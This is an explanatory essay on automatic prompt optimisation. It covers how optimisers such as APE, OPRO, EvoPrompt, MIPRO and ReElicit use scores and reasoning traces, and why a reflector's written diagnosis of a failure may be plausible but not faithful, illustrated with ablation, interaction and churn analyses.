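# Scores, reasoning traces and written diagnoses in automatic prompt optimisation

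## Prompts, scores, traces and what counts as explaining a failure

Automatic prompt optimisation uses an algorithm to improve the written instructions, or prompt, that a language model receives along with each input, without changing the model itself. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, give the usual reasons for doing this. Retraining a model is expensive, and for many of the best models it may be impossible because the companies that own them do not release the weights (the numbers set during training). Writing a good prompt by hand takes intuition and a lot of trial and error.

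An optimiser automates the trial and error of improving a prompt for a language model, called the target model. It needs example inputs, usually with correct answers, and a score, which is a number that measures how good an output is. The score is normally 1 or 0 for a question with one right answer. For looser tasks it can be a fraction, such as the share of listed requirements that a reply meets.

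The goal has a compact form. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its right answer, $M(x;p)$ for the target model's output under prompt $p$, and $s$ for the score. The best prompt is then

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,s(M(x;p),\,y)\,\right],$$

the one with the highest expected score over the task's examples. Nobody can compute that expectation, since it runs over every input the task might ever supply, and over the randomness in the model's own sampling as well. What an optimiser can compute is an average over some finite set $D$:

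$$\hat S(p,D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} s(M(x;p),\,y).$$

Published definitions differ over what the expectation covers. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes it over the training examples, and *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) takes it over the validation examples. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) takes it over the whole task and caps the number of runs. This last definition describes what a user wants. The other two are closer to what a program can maximise, but a prompt can do well on the examples and badly on the whole task.

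### One round of the loop

Suppose a plumbing firm wants a language model to sort incoming messages into urgent and routine. A dispatcher has labelled 60 old messages. The starting prompt is "Decide whether this message is urgent or routine". The scorer is a few lines of code that gives 1 when the whole reply is the right word and 0 otherwise.

The optimiser first runs the target model on five of the messages and scores two replies right and three wrong. Then it has a language model (possibly the same one) propose a new prompt. To choose between the two prompts, it runs both on 20 other messages. The old prompt gets 11 right and the new one gets 15, so the optimiser keeps the new prompt and starts the next round from it.

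In *What Should the Reflector See?*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) describe most current methods as versions of this cycle. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out an eight-step variant that stops after three rounds. The comparison at the end of a round is the acceptance test. Some optimisers skip this test and replace the old prompt with the new one, an approach Melcer and colleagues call naive selection.

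The 60 messages fall into three groups of 20, and the optimiser has different rights over each. It may read everything about the training messages, including the labels. From the validation messages it gets scores, which it uses to choose between prompts, but under the rules of Agrawal and colleagues it has no direct access to their contents. The test messages are the held-out examples: they play no part in writing or choosing the prompt, and the experimenter uses them only to measure the final one. (Names vary. The validation set is a "calibration set" for Zhou and Cheng and a "selection set" elsewhere.)

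The validation score is not good enough for that last measurement, partly because it is noisy. If five of the 20 validation messages went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong, the gain would be 0.20. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the variance of such a gain on fresh examples as $(q-\Delta^2)/n$, where $q$ is the share of examples on which the two prompts score differently, $\Delta$ is the true gain and $n$ is the number of examples. With $q = 0.30$ and the observed gain of 0.20 used as an estimate of $\Delta$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.26/20} \approx 0.11$, more than half the gain.

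Choosing the highest-scoring of several prompts adds a bias on top of the noise. If four rewrites are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.10 above the true value on average. Hu and Tang measured this effect, the winner's curse of their title, in loops where Qwen models (a family of open-weight Chinese models) rewrote their own instructions. With 16 selection examples, the loop's own score for its final prompt exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 examples, the excess was 1 to 5 points. A firm that chooses its prompt using 20 validation messages should therefore assume that its score of 15 out of 20 is probably too high.

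### What the optimiser gets to see

Most of the differences between methods follow from how much the optimiser learns after a run, which can be very little or quite a lot. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) notes that recent optimisers all pursue the same objective and differ mainly in how they infer improvements.

The least informative signal is one average score per prompt, such as 0.55 for the old prompt and 0.75 for the new one. An optimiser can make some progress with this alone. OPRO, for instance, shows a language model earlier prompts with their scores and asks it to write a better one. Score-only optimisers choose new prompts from earlier prompts and their scores, without reading the runs.

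Per-example scores give more information than an average. Two prompts that both get 11 messages right may fail on different ones, so each handles some messages that the other gets wrong, which the average doesn't show. Per-example scores also let the optimiser look for what the failures have in common, but they don't show why an example failed. A 0 for "Water is coming through the ceiling" could mean that the model judged the message routine, or that it replied "This sounds urgent to me" when the scorer accepts only a single word.

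Text about the run makes those two cases easy to tell apart. It includes the trace, which is the written record of the run with its reasoning, tool calls, intermediate results and final output, and feedback such as the right answer, a judge's comments or an error message. Agrawal and colleagues point out that scorers often produce useful text and then discard it. For example, a compiler prints exactly what is wrong with a program, but the scorer returns only a 0. Their optimiser, GEPA, passes such text to a reflector, a language model that reads the runs, writes a diagnosis and proposes a new prompt. Optimisers that work this way are called reflective. *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization* (2026) splits the job into two questions, where to look and what edit to make. Per-example scores partly answer the first, and the text helps a great deal with the second.

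*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much more text can help than a score, in principle, when a learner must find a hidden chain of $L$ reasoning steps with $|S|$ possibilities at each step. The paper measures difficulty by, roughly, the length of the longest series of attempts in which feedback on the earlier attempts never determines the reward of the next one. If the learner is told only whether the whole chain is right, difficulty grows as $|S|^L$. If it is told which step went wrong first, difficulty grows as $|S| \cdot L$. With a correction of that step, it grows as $L$, and with the full solution it is constant. For five steps with ten options each, ignoring constant factors, the four difficulties are 100,000, 50, 5 and 1.

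The result assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback and that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no rival hypothesis fits it better than the true one. If the feedback is random text, the difficulty is infinite. A compiler message plausibly meets both conditions, but a language model's opinion about why a run failed may not.

### A diagnosis is a causal claim

"The prompt has no definition of 'urgent'" is a description, which anyone can check by reading the prompt. Saying that the model fails because the definition is missing is a diagnosis. It implies that adding a definition would change the results, and reading the prompt isn't enough to tell whether that is true.

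Philosophers call this an interventionist reading of "because". On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. The probabilities matter here because a target model may answer the same message differently on two runs. A good explanation therefore shows what would have happened under other conditions. The entry's example of a failed explanation is a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills do not explain this because he would not become pregnant if he stopped taking them.

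The intervention may affect the outcome only through the factor in question. The encyclopedia's companion entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, calls such an intervention "surgical". If patients recover because receiving a drug cheers them up, giving them the drug changed the outcome, even though its chemistry had no effect.

Prompt edits usually change more than one thing. Suppose the plumbing firm's reflector attributes the failures to the missing definition and writes this new prompt: "A message is urgent if water is escaping or the heating has failed. Otherwise it is routine. Reply with one word." The score rises from 11 to 15, but the edit added both a definition and an instruction to reply with one word. Testing each separately would show which one mattered. If the definition alone leaves the score at 11 and the instruction alone raises it to 15, the reflector's diagnosis was wrong.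 The model could already recognise urgent messages and was losing points because it answered in sentences.

Even a true diagnosis holds only under certain conditions. The one-word instruction, for example, would make no difference if the scorer accepted whole sentences. Two features can also work jointly. For example, a definition may help only once the replies have the right form, in which case neither feature is the sole cause.

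### Plausible, useful, faithful

The reflector's diagnosis in this example was wrong, although it sounded sensible and led to a better prompt. People who read optimisers' logs can easily miss the error, because the sensible explanation and the better prompt both look like evidence that the diagnosis was right.

The terms "plausible" and "faithful" come from research on explaining neural networks. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the process behind the model's decision. A faithful diagnosis therefore names what actually produced the failures. They argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

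A diagnosis is useful if the edit it prompts raises the score, and it can be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg give a fictional example. A system is supposed to highlight the words that drove a model's answer, but it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users soon make better decisions because they learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, although none of the highlights reflect the model's reasoning.

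Something similar can happen in prompt optimisation. Melcer and colleagues ran a reflective optimiser on three sets of hard questions and deliberately fed it false "correct" answers, for instance by adding a random number to the solution of an arithmetic problem, so anything the reflector concluded from the mismatch between reply and answer had a false premise. They found no significant drop in test accuracy compared with true answers. They explain this by saying that the edits mostly supply formatting and general advice, such as working step by step, and seldom draw on any particular question. The experiment could have missed modest harm. With 30 runs per condition and no acceptance test, it had about a 79 per cent chance of detecting a large effect, and the versions with an acceptance test had only five runs each. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that edits help because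 the diagnoses behind them are correct.

A correct diagnosis can also fail to improve performance if the reflector words the remedy badly or the target model doesn't follow it.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, so they want to measure how faithful an explanation is. That still requires something to measure, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the minimum condition, which is that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. The acceptance test can refute the claim that an edit is useful, but not the reflector's explanation of why.

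### Four links where an explanation can break

Four steps, listed below, lie between what happened inside the target model and a better score, and the optimiser measures the score only after the last step. Whether an edit raises the score therefore does not show whether the diagnosis was right.

1. From the model's computation to its trace. Tool outputs and final replies are records of what happened. Written reasoning is different, because the model generates it and can leave out whatever tipped the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warned that language models' explanations of themselves lean towards the convincing at the expense of the accurate, and put this down to how developers train them.

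2. From the trace to the diagnosis. The reflector may misread a perfectly good trace, or barely use it. With GPT-4 as reflector, Ma and colleagues got much the same complaints about a prompt from real errors and from fabricated ones, which suggests that GPT-4 was guessing from what it already knew about the task.

3. From the diagnosis to the edit. The new prompt may do more than the diagnosis calls for, as the plumbing firm's did, or do it clumsily. Ma and colleagues took prompts from the first two rounds of a reflective optimiser and searched for rewordings with the same meaning. On most tasks the best rewording beat anything the optimiser reached by itself, so the right content had been sitting in the wrong words.

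4. From the edit to the score. The target model may not do what the new prompt tells it. When Ma and colleagues inserted easily checked instructions, such as including the word "Alright", Llama-2-70B-chat complied less than half the time in most rounds and GPT-3.5-Turbo less than 30 per cent of the time. Those are 2023 models, and Agrawal and colleagues credit GEPA's results partly to better instruction-following since. Noise in the score has not gone away, however. In one run in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), the optimiser accepted a single edit out of 20. On the examples used for selection it raised F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, from 0.620 to 0.776. On held-out examples F1 fell by 3.22 points.

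## How optimisers search when they see only scores

How much a score-only optimiser can learn depends on whether it gets one average per prompt or one score per example.

Suppose two prompts for a set of 100 physics problems each get 70 right. The first doesn't mention units, and the target model fails 30 problems that need a conversion, say from miles to kilometres. The second covers units but doesn't specify an answer format, and the model fails 30 other problems because it writes "one half" where the scorer accepts only 0.5. An average over 100 right-or-wrong answers can take 101 values, so it carries at most $\log_2 101 \approx 6.7$ bits of information. Both prompts have the same average, so an optimiser that sees only averages has no basis for treating them differently.

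Scoring each of the 100 problems separately gives the optimiser up to 100 bits. About $2.9 \times 10^{25}$ patterns of right and wrong answers average to 70, and the separate scores identify which one occurred. They also show that the two prompts fail on different problems, so a combination of them might get all 100 right. They don't show why the model failed on any problem. The same 30 problems would have scored 0 if the model had converted every distance correctly but written "8 km" where the scorer accepted only "8".

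The best-known procedures for searching with scores date from 2022 to 2024. Their target models are long out of date, so their reported accuracies are only of historical interest, but researchers still use the procedures as baselines for newer optimisers. Most of these older procedures also use something besides scores.

### Guessing instructions, then learning from a list

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer). APE gives a language model a few of the task's inputs with their correct answers and has it guess what instruction could have produced them. It collects many guesses, runs the target model with each one on a random subset of the training examples, and keeps the top few per cent. It drops guesses early if they do badly on a small subset, so most of the runs go to the promising ones.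 APE can then score paraphrases of the remaining guesses, which the language model writes.

On 24 simple language tasks, with OpenAI's InstructGPT as the target, APE's instructions scored 0.810 on average, against 0.749 for instructions that people had written. The paraphrasing step raised the general quality of the pool, but the best instruction tended to stay the same, so Zhou and colleagues left the step out by default. Paraphrasing looked better in the later comparison by Ma and colleagues, where it matched reflection on many tasks. Without paraphrasing, APE uses scores only to choose among its guesses and doesn't improve them.

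*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPRO, which feeds the scores back to the language model. At each step, OPRO shows the model the 20 best prompts so far, in ascending order of score, along with three training examples and their answers. It asks the model eight times for a prompt that will score higher, scores the eight replies and updates the list. A full run takes 200 steps. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the test accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-L was 60.8 per cent with the starting prompt, "Let's solve the problem", and 80.2 per cent with OPRO's "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step".

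The language model made some use of the scores. When Yang and colleagues hid them but kept the prompts in order, OPRO did worse. When they asked for 50 prompts at once, with only the starting prompt as history, none beat that prompt on GSM8K.

"Large Language Models as Optimizers" also tests language models on a purely numerical problem, finding the slope and intercept of a line from earlier guesses and their errors. If the error fell as the guess moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the models to try (8, 4) next. A series of numerical guesses can show which direction to try next, but the next step in a series of prompts is much less clear. With PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8 per cent on GSM8K and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5 per cent. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" combines the two but scored only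 49.4 per cent, so estimating each phrase's contribution from the first two scores would have given a very inaccurate prediction of the third.

Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the random training examples with error cases, and the results were about the same. They concluded that the errors alone did not give the language model enough information to identify the cause. They proposed adding richer feedback about the errors, which is what reflective optimisers do.

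### Breeding prompts

Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions and breed new ones from the best. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, applied this to prompts, with a language model doing the breeding. In the genetic version, the program picks two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores:

$$P(\text{prompt } i) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

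The language model blends the two parent prompts (crossover) and then alters the result (mutation). After $N$ prompts have produced $N$ offspring, the program keeps the $N$ highest-scoring of the combined $2N$. The language model receives no scores or task examples. The program uses scores only to choose which prompts breed and which survive.

A second version, based on an algorithm called differential evolution, takes two prompts from the population and alters only the parts where they differ. This rule rests on a causal hypothesis drawn from scores, that whatever two surviving prompts share is probably helping. The hypothesis has some support. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, accuracy was 75.6 per cent with the rule and 69.9 per cent when the language model could alter everything. But a useless phrase can also survive because it sat next to a useful one in a successful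 ancestor. Biologists call this hitchhiking, and the rule cannot detect it.

On 22 hard reasoning tasks with GPT-3.5 as the target, the second version of EvoPrompt beat "Let's think step by step" by 3.5 points on average and by up to 25. Yang and colleagues, who had a rival method, found that EvoPrompt made performance worse on GSM8K when it started from two generic prompts. They attributed this to the lack of examples. That mechanism seems right to me, because if neither parent prompt mentions arithmetic, the language model gets no indication that the task involves any.

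*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves both prompts and the instructions for rewriting them. Each member of its population contains prompts and a rewriting instruction, such as "Make a variant of the prompt". The program scores two members on 100 random training questions and overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner.

Fernando and colleagues hid the scores from the language model because, in early experiments, it didn't seem to understand them and copied prompts from the list. One of their nine rewriting methods lists the prompts from worst to best but tells the model that the order is best to worst, because with the true description its new prompts were too similar to the last entry. Another method uses more than scores, showing the model a correct worked solution and asking what instruction led to it.

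Promptbreeder's best prompt for GSM8K was the single word "SOLUTION", which scored 83.9 per cent with PaLM 2-L, ahead of OPRO's 80.2. The search did not show why the prompt worked, but Fernando and colleagues called it unintuitively simple and took it as further evidence that language models are sensitive to wording.

### Choosing combinations with a statistical model

OPRO relies on a language model to work out which parts of a prompt earned the score. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, gave that job to a statistical model instead. Their optimiser, MIPRO, is the basis of MIPROv2 in the programming library DSPy. It handles programs that call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each step and a score only for the final output. It works in three stages:

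1. It runs training inputs through the program and saves the runs that score well. The inputs and outputs of each step in those runs become candidate demonstrations, or worked examples to include in the prompt.
2. A language model writes several candidate instructions for each step, using a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some of the demonstrations.
3. The optimiser tries combinations of instructions and demonstrations on small random batches. The statistical model learns which choices turn up more often in high-scoring trials than in low-scoring ones, and uses this to pick the next combination. Every so often the optimiser runs the leading combinations on the full training set.

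Small batches give noisy scores, but the statistical model pools evidence across many trials and can find choices that work well together. However, the menu is fixed after the second stage, so if none of its instructions mentions units, further scoring cannot add one that does.

With Llama-3-8B as the target model, MIPRO beat the other optimisers on five of seven tasks, by up to 13 points. Demonstrations usually contributed more than instructions. On a task of predicting heart disease from patient data, searching over instructions alone left test accuracy at about 26 per cent, while a random search over demonstrations reached 79 per cent. Instructions contributed more on a question-answering task in which the required answer format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date or a place. On that task, instructions alone scored 14.6, demonstrations alone scored 10.4, and the two together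 scored 23.3.

The heart-disease task has two possible answers, so guessing should get roughly half right. An accuracy of 26 per cent suggests that something other than poor medical judgement was involved, perhaps replies in a format that the scorer couldn't parse. The demonstrations may have fixed the format, the judgement or both, and the average scores don't show which.

The table shows what the language model that writes new prompts gets to see in each method.

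| Method | Earlier prompts | Their scores | Task examples | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE | Only when paraphrasing | No | Yes | No |
| OPRO | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| EvoPrompt | Yes | No | No | No |
| Promptbreeder | Yes | No | Within correct solutions | Correct solutions, in one rewriting method |
| MIPRO | No | No | Yes | Successful ones |

Of these five, only EvoPrompt is strictly score-only. APE and OPRO are given task examples but not runs. MIPRO copies parts of successful runs into the prompt but does not analyse why other runs failed.

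### ReElicit, an optimiser for when scores are all there is

Sometimes scores are the only feedback an optimiser can get. For example, privacy rules may stop a hospital from sharing patients' conversations. In other cases the score doesn't belong to any particular run. *Embedding by Elicitation* (Lin, Letham and colleagues, 2026) gives user satisfaction, retention and the rate of safety incidents as examples. A company might test a prompt on thousands of users for weeks and get back one number. If a few more users cancel their subscriptions, there may be no single reply that caused it.

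Lin and colleagues, who work at Meta, designed ReElicit for this situation. It receives a description of the task and one average score per prompt. Its central idea is to describe prompts by a few numerical features, which gives the search something like the slope and intercept in OPRO's line-fitting problem. A run goes as follows:

1. A language model writes five varied prompts from the task description, and the program scores them.
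2. The language model reads the prompts with their scores and names a few features that seem to separate good prompts from bad ones. For each feature it describes what a value of 0 and a value of 1 would mean. It does this five times independently.
3. The language model rates every prompt on every feature. It doesn't see the scores at this point, so it can't simply give high ratings to the prompts that did well.
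4. The program tests how well each set of features predicts the scores of prompts left out of the fit, and keeps the best set. From the second round on, the previous set competes too.
5. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates both the score at any point in the feature space and the uncertainty of that estimate, helps choose five new points to try. Points can be attractive because the predicted score is high or because the uncertainty is.
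6. The language model writes a prompt to match each point, rates the prompt on the features, and revises it where the ratings miss the target.
7. The program scores the five new prompts and goes back to step 2. After five rounds of this it has scored 30 prompts, and it returns the best one.

This is very little information. On a task with 250 questions, each average carries just under 8 bits, so the whole run yields fewer than 240 bits. Question-by-question scores for a single prompt would carry up to 250 bits.

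Lin and colleagues tested ReElicit on ten reasoning and knowledge tasks, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target model and 30 repeats per task. They compared it with versions of APE, OPRO, Promptbreeder and the reflective method TextGrad, all restricted to average scores. ReElicit matched or beat the other method in 81 per cent of pairwise comparisons, against 58 per cent for OPRO, the next best. On every task, ReElicit was either the best method or statistically tied with the best.

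The margins were mostly small. ReElicit had the highest average outright on four of the ten tasks, but led by more than two points on only one, evaluating true-or-false expressions, where it scored 76.8 per cent against APE's 71.9. The reported scores also come from the same questions that the optimiser used to choose its prompts, so the winner's curse inflates them. Every method picked the best of 30 prompts, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the scores.

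Lin and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. Skipping the revisions in step 6 lowered the score by 0.9 points on average, and choosing points at random in step 5 lowered it by 0.7. Keeping the first set of features for the whole run lowered it by only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Updated features predicted scores better but made no clear difference to the final prompt. Features that the language model named after seeing five scores were therefore about as useful for the search as features that drew on up to 25. This suggests that much of the features' value came from what the language model already knew about such tasks.

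A theorem in the paper says when a search over features can be expected to find a good prompt. If $f$ is the true score, $x^*$ the best possible prompt and $x_t$ the prompt that the search settles on, then

$$f(x^*) - f(x_t) \le \delta + 2BL\eta_t.$$

Here $\delta$ is how far $x_t$ falls short of the best prompt according to the features, and $\eta_t$ is the largest gap between the features in use and an ideal set. $B$ and $L$ limit how sharply the score can change as the ideal features change. The theorem assumes that an ideal set exists and that scores vary smoothly along it. The three near-identical prompts in OPRO's experiments scored very differently, which is a reason to doubt these assumptions, though those scores come from a 2023 model without instruction training. Nobody can measure $\eta_t$, so a user can't work out from the bound how good a particular prompt is.

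### Whether readable features explain a failure

ReElicit's features look a lot like diagnoses. In one run on a task that involved spotting which of two statements is sarcastic, an early feature was how strongly the prompt emphasised pragmatic analysis, such as considering the speaker's intent and the audience's likely interpretation. The language model's explanation was that this "causally affects performance" because such analysis is crucial. By the fifth round, one feature was how far the prompt avoided dwelling on intent and audience. The language model's explanation was that this also causally affected performance, because too much context leads to complexity and ambiguity.

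The language model gave a plausible reason for each of two opposite pieces of advice. It used causal language because ReElicit's instructions require it to state why each feature causally affects performance. The program checks whether the features predict scores but never checks the reasons.

The features are more credible than the reasons because predictions based on them can be proved wrong. ReElicit writes prompts with chosen feature values and measures the results. Prompts that came closer to their target values were more likely to beat the best score so far. This is close to an intervention, but it may not change one feature alone, since a rewrite that adds sarcasm cues may also change the prompt's length, tone and order.

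Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing How to Edit*, tried to explain why prompts fail by splitting the score into parts. They trained a model to predict, from the text of a question and a prompt, whether the target model would usually answer correctly. It also predicts four named measures, such as how consistent the answers are across repeated runs. When it predicts failure, the system finds the measures that contributed most to that prediction and edits the prompt to address them. The predictor was right 83.7 per cent of the time. However, these measures explain only the prediction, and the target model may be failing for some other reason.

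Averages can still yield causal information if the optimiser varies one feature at a time. Suppose a prompt for the physics problems with neither unit guidance nor a specified answer format gets 40 right, and a prompt with both gets 100. Together with the two scores of 70, these results show that each addition raises the score by 30, provided nothing else differs between the prompts. Statistical analysis of past edits relies on such comparisons. But the four averages would be the same whether the unit guidance corrected the model's conversions or merely stopped it writing "km" after the number.

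## Finding causes from scores by comparing edits and examples

The basic experiment for comparing prompts this way is an ablation, which means deleting one part of a prompt, rerunning the target model on the same examples, and comparing the results. The same method works for adding or replacing one part.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a small example. The prompt is a word problem about how long some workers need to finish a jigsaw puzzle, and the model normally answers 1 (one hour). The experimenters removed three parts of the prompt, one at a time, and ran the model five times without each part.

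| Part removed | The five answers | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the puzzle and speed of the workers | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Requirement to convert the units of the answer | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 5 of 5 |
| Instruction to report a smaller number than the calculated one | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 of 5 |

The unit conversion clearly matters, since without it the model answers in minutes. But the result for the puzzle's size and the workers' speed is misleading. Without those numbers the model could not calculate the answer, so it guessed a small number of hours, usually 1, which was also the original answer.

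Whether the instruction to report a smaller number had any effect seems to have depended on another part of the prompt. One of the runs without the unit conversion gave 30, which followed the instruction, although the instruction otherwise looks useless.

An ablation shows which words affect the score for one model, one set of examples and one version of the rest of the prompt. The effect can reverse on another task. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) reports ablations of prompts written by an optimiser called SAPO. Removing the description of the model's role raised the score by 0.021 on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, but lowered it by 0.074 on T-Eval, a test of tool use.

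Ablations don't show why the words matter. Deleting a set of instructions also shortens the prompt, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so a higher score could mean that the instructions were bad or that the prompt was too long.

### When parts of a prompt depend on each other

Two parts interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines the interaction of three parts as a leftover, and the same definition for two parts is

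$$I = Y_{\text{both}} - (Y_{\text{base}} + \Delta_a + \Delta_b),$$

where $Y_{\text{base}}$ is the score with neither part, $Y_{\text{both}}$ is the score with both, and each $\Delta$ is the gain from adding one part alone. In the physics example, unit guidance and an answer format each raised the score from 40 to 70 alone and to 100 together, so the interaction is $100 - (40 + 30 + 30) = 0$.

Suppose instead that unit guidance alone leaves the score at 40, because the model still writes its answers to those problems in words. The interaction is now $100 - (40 + 0 + 30) = 30$. Removing unit guidance from the full prompt lowers the score by 30 points, even though adding it to the bare prompt doesn't change the score. Both measurements are correct, but neither is enough on its own to describe what the guidance does.

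Redundant parts cause the opposite problem. If a prompt says "answer in digits" twice, deleting either copy leaves the score at 100, so neither appears to matter. A remedy is the Shapley value, one of several methods that *ProCut* (2025) considers for finding text to cut from long prompts. A part's Shapley value is the average gain in score from adding it, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. Whichever copy is added first raises the score by 30 points and the other adds nothing, so each is worth 15 on average. The exact calculation requires scoring every combination of parts, which means 1,024 prompts for ten parts.

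The interaction between an instruction and the wording of a user's message can be large. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how much more often models chose a suggested answer when the message asserted it confidently. The increase was 20.5 points normally and 40.2 points when the prompt also told the model to verify independently. The instruction made models less likely to choose the suggested answer on average, but mostly when the wording was not assertive. The measured effect of deleting the instruction would therefore depend on how confident the users in the test set sounded.

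*PRISM* (2026) tested 15 pairs of instructions that asked a judge, a language model that scores outputs, to give more or less weight to particular qualities. The interactions between paired instructions were typically about a third as large as the main effects. Interactions of that size make predictions based on the main effects alone less precise, but usually don't reverse the predicted direction.

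Many experimenters test only some of the possible interactions because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added feature. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied four features of an instruction file. Testing every combination would have needed 120 conditions, so the experiment covered the four main effects and three of the six interactions between pairs of features.

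*Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces aPSF, an optimiser that changes one part of a prompt at a time. A language model first divides the prompt into parts suited to the task, such as a reasoning procedure and an output format. At each step, aPSF tries four new versions of one part and attributes any change in score to that part. An ordinary optimiser may reject an edit that improves the reasoning instructions but damages the output format, and so lose the improvement.

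On four sets of maths problems, aPSF's average accuracy was between 0.2 and 2.2 points higher than the best rival's, depending on the models. Its evidence about individual edits is much weaker. aPSF accepts an edit if the new prompt gets just one more of 50 validation examples right, a gain of 0.02. If the old and new prompts score differently on five examples, Hu and Tang's formula gives a standard error of about 0.045 for that gain. Changing one part at a time avoids mixing up the effects of different parts, but the measured effect of each edit is still noisy.

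### Which examples an edit repairs and breaks

An average also hides which examples changed. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, compare every example before and after an edit. Let $R$ be the set of examples that went from wrong to right and $G$ the set that went from right to wrong. The net change $N$ and the churn $C$ are

$$N = |R| - |G|, \qquad C = |R| + |G|.$$

An edit that fixes two examples and breaks none has the same net gain as one that fixes ten and breaks eight, but its churn, the number of examples whose result changes, is 2 rather than 18.

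Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser, RFDPO, uses GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for smaller OpenAI models. One of their tasks was to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the target, the starting prompt got 35 of 49 test questions right and the final one got 36, after repairing seven answers and breaking six. Churn, the total number of answers repaired or broken, was at least five times the net change in five of the nine combinations of task and model that they report.

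The lists of repaired and broken examples can help explain an edit's effect. If adding guidance about units repairs 30 physics problems and all of them need a conversion, the guidance is probably affecting how the model handles units. A 30-point rise in the average score alone would fit many other explanations.

Some outcomes change by chance. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following questions, one outcome changed, compared with ten after an edit. This suggests that the edit caused most of the ten changes, but it was a single check, and the two comparisons began from different prompts.

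From the second round on, RFDPO also gives GPT-5 a report listing every example that its last edit fixed or broke, with the new wrong answers and the earlier text of each section the edit changed. GPT-5 is instructed to work out which change caused which result, keep the helpful changes and undo the harmful ones.

Mitra and Mahmud tested the report on the hearsay task with GPT-4o-mini as the target. They did five runs with the report and five without, all continuing from the same first-round prompt. With the report, an average of 3.1 of the 25 training examples changed outcome per round, compared with 5.2 without it. The net gains were nearly the same, at 0.3 and 0.2 examples per round. Test accuracy fell in both groups, by 5.3 points with the report and 5.7 without.

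The drop in churn had a p-value of 0.024, but Mitra and Mahmud compared eight outcomes and did not correct for this. They call the experiment exploratory. Although the two groups started the third round from different prompts, the gap had already appeared in the second round, when 3.8 examples changed with the report and 6.2 without it.

Even if the effect is real, GPT-5 may have edited more cautiously without identifying any causes. The report came with an instruction to leave wording alone unless there was evidence against it, and the other group didn't get that instruction.

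### Splitting one score into several

We can know that an edit fixed an example without knowing what was wrong with the earlier answer. For the physics problems, we could find out by using a scorer that marks the quantity and the format separately.

*Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) combines this idea with ablation. Its agent carries out simulated science experiments in ScienceWorld, a text-based environment, and has three components, each meant to prevent a particular kind of error. The experimenters defined the errors in advance, removed one component at a time, and counted how many of 241 tasks contained the matching error. The count rose from 4 to 28 without the library of skill cards, from 0 to 30 without the checks on actions, and from 14 to 48 without the memory. These counts are evidence about how the components help, which a fall in the overall score would not provide. However, each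 reduced version ran only once.

The four measures in *Knowing How to Edit* describe the target model's behaviour rather than its errors. For each measure, Chen and colleagues list typical causes of a poor score, and a language model checks the prompt for them.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Typical suspects when it is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens | Conflicting instructions, a long preamble |
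| Stability | Similarity in meaning between repeated answers | No fixed output format |
| Influence of the prompt | Fall in the entropy (spread) of the answers when the prompt joins the question | Vague advice such as "answer carefully" |
| Difficulty of the question | Entropy of the answers with no prompt | Ambiguity or missing assumptions in the question |

Each suspect is only a hypothesis until someone tests it, for instance by adding an output format and measuring stability again.

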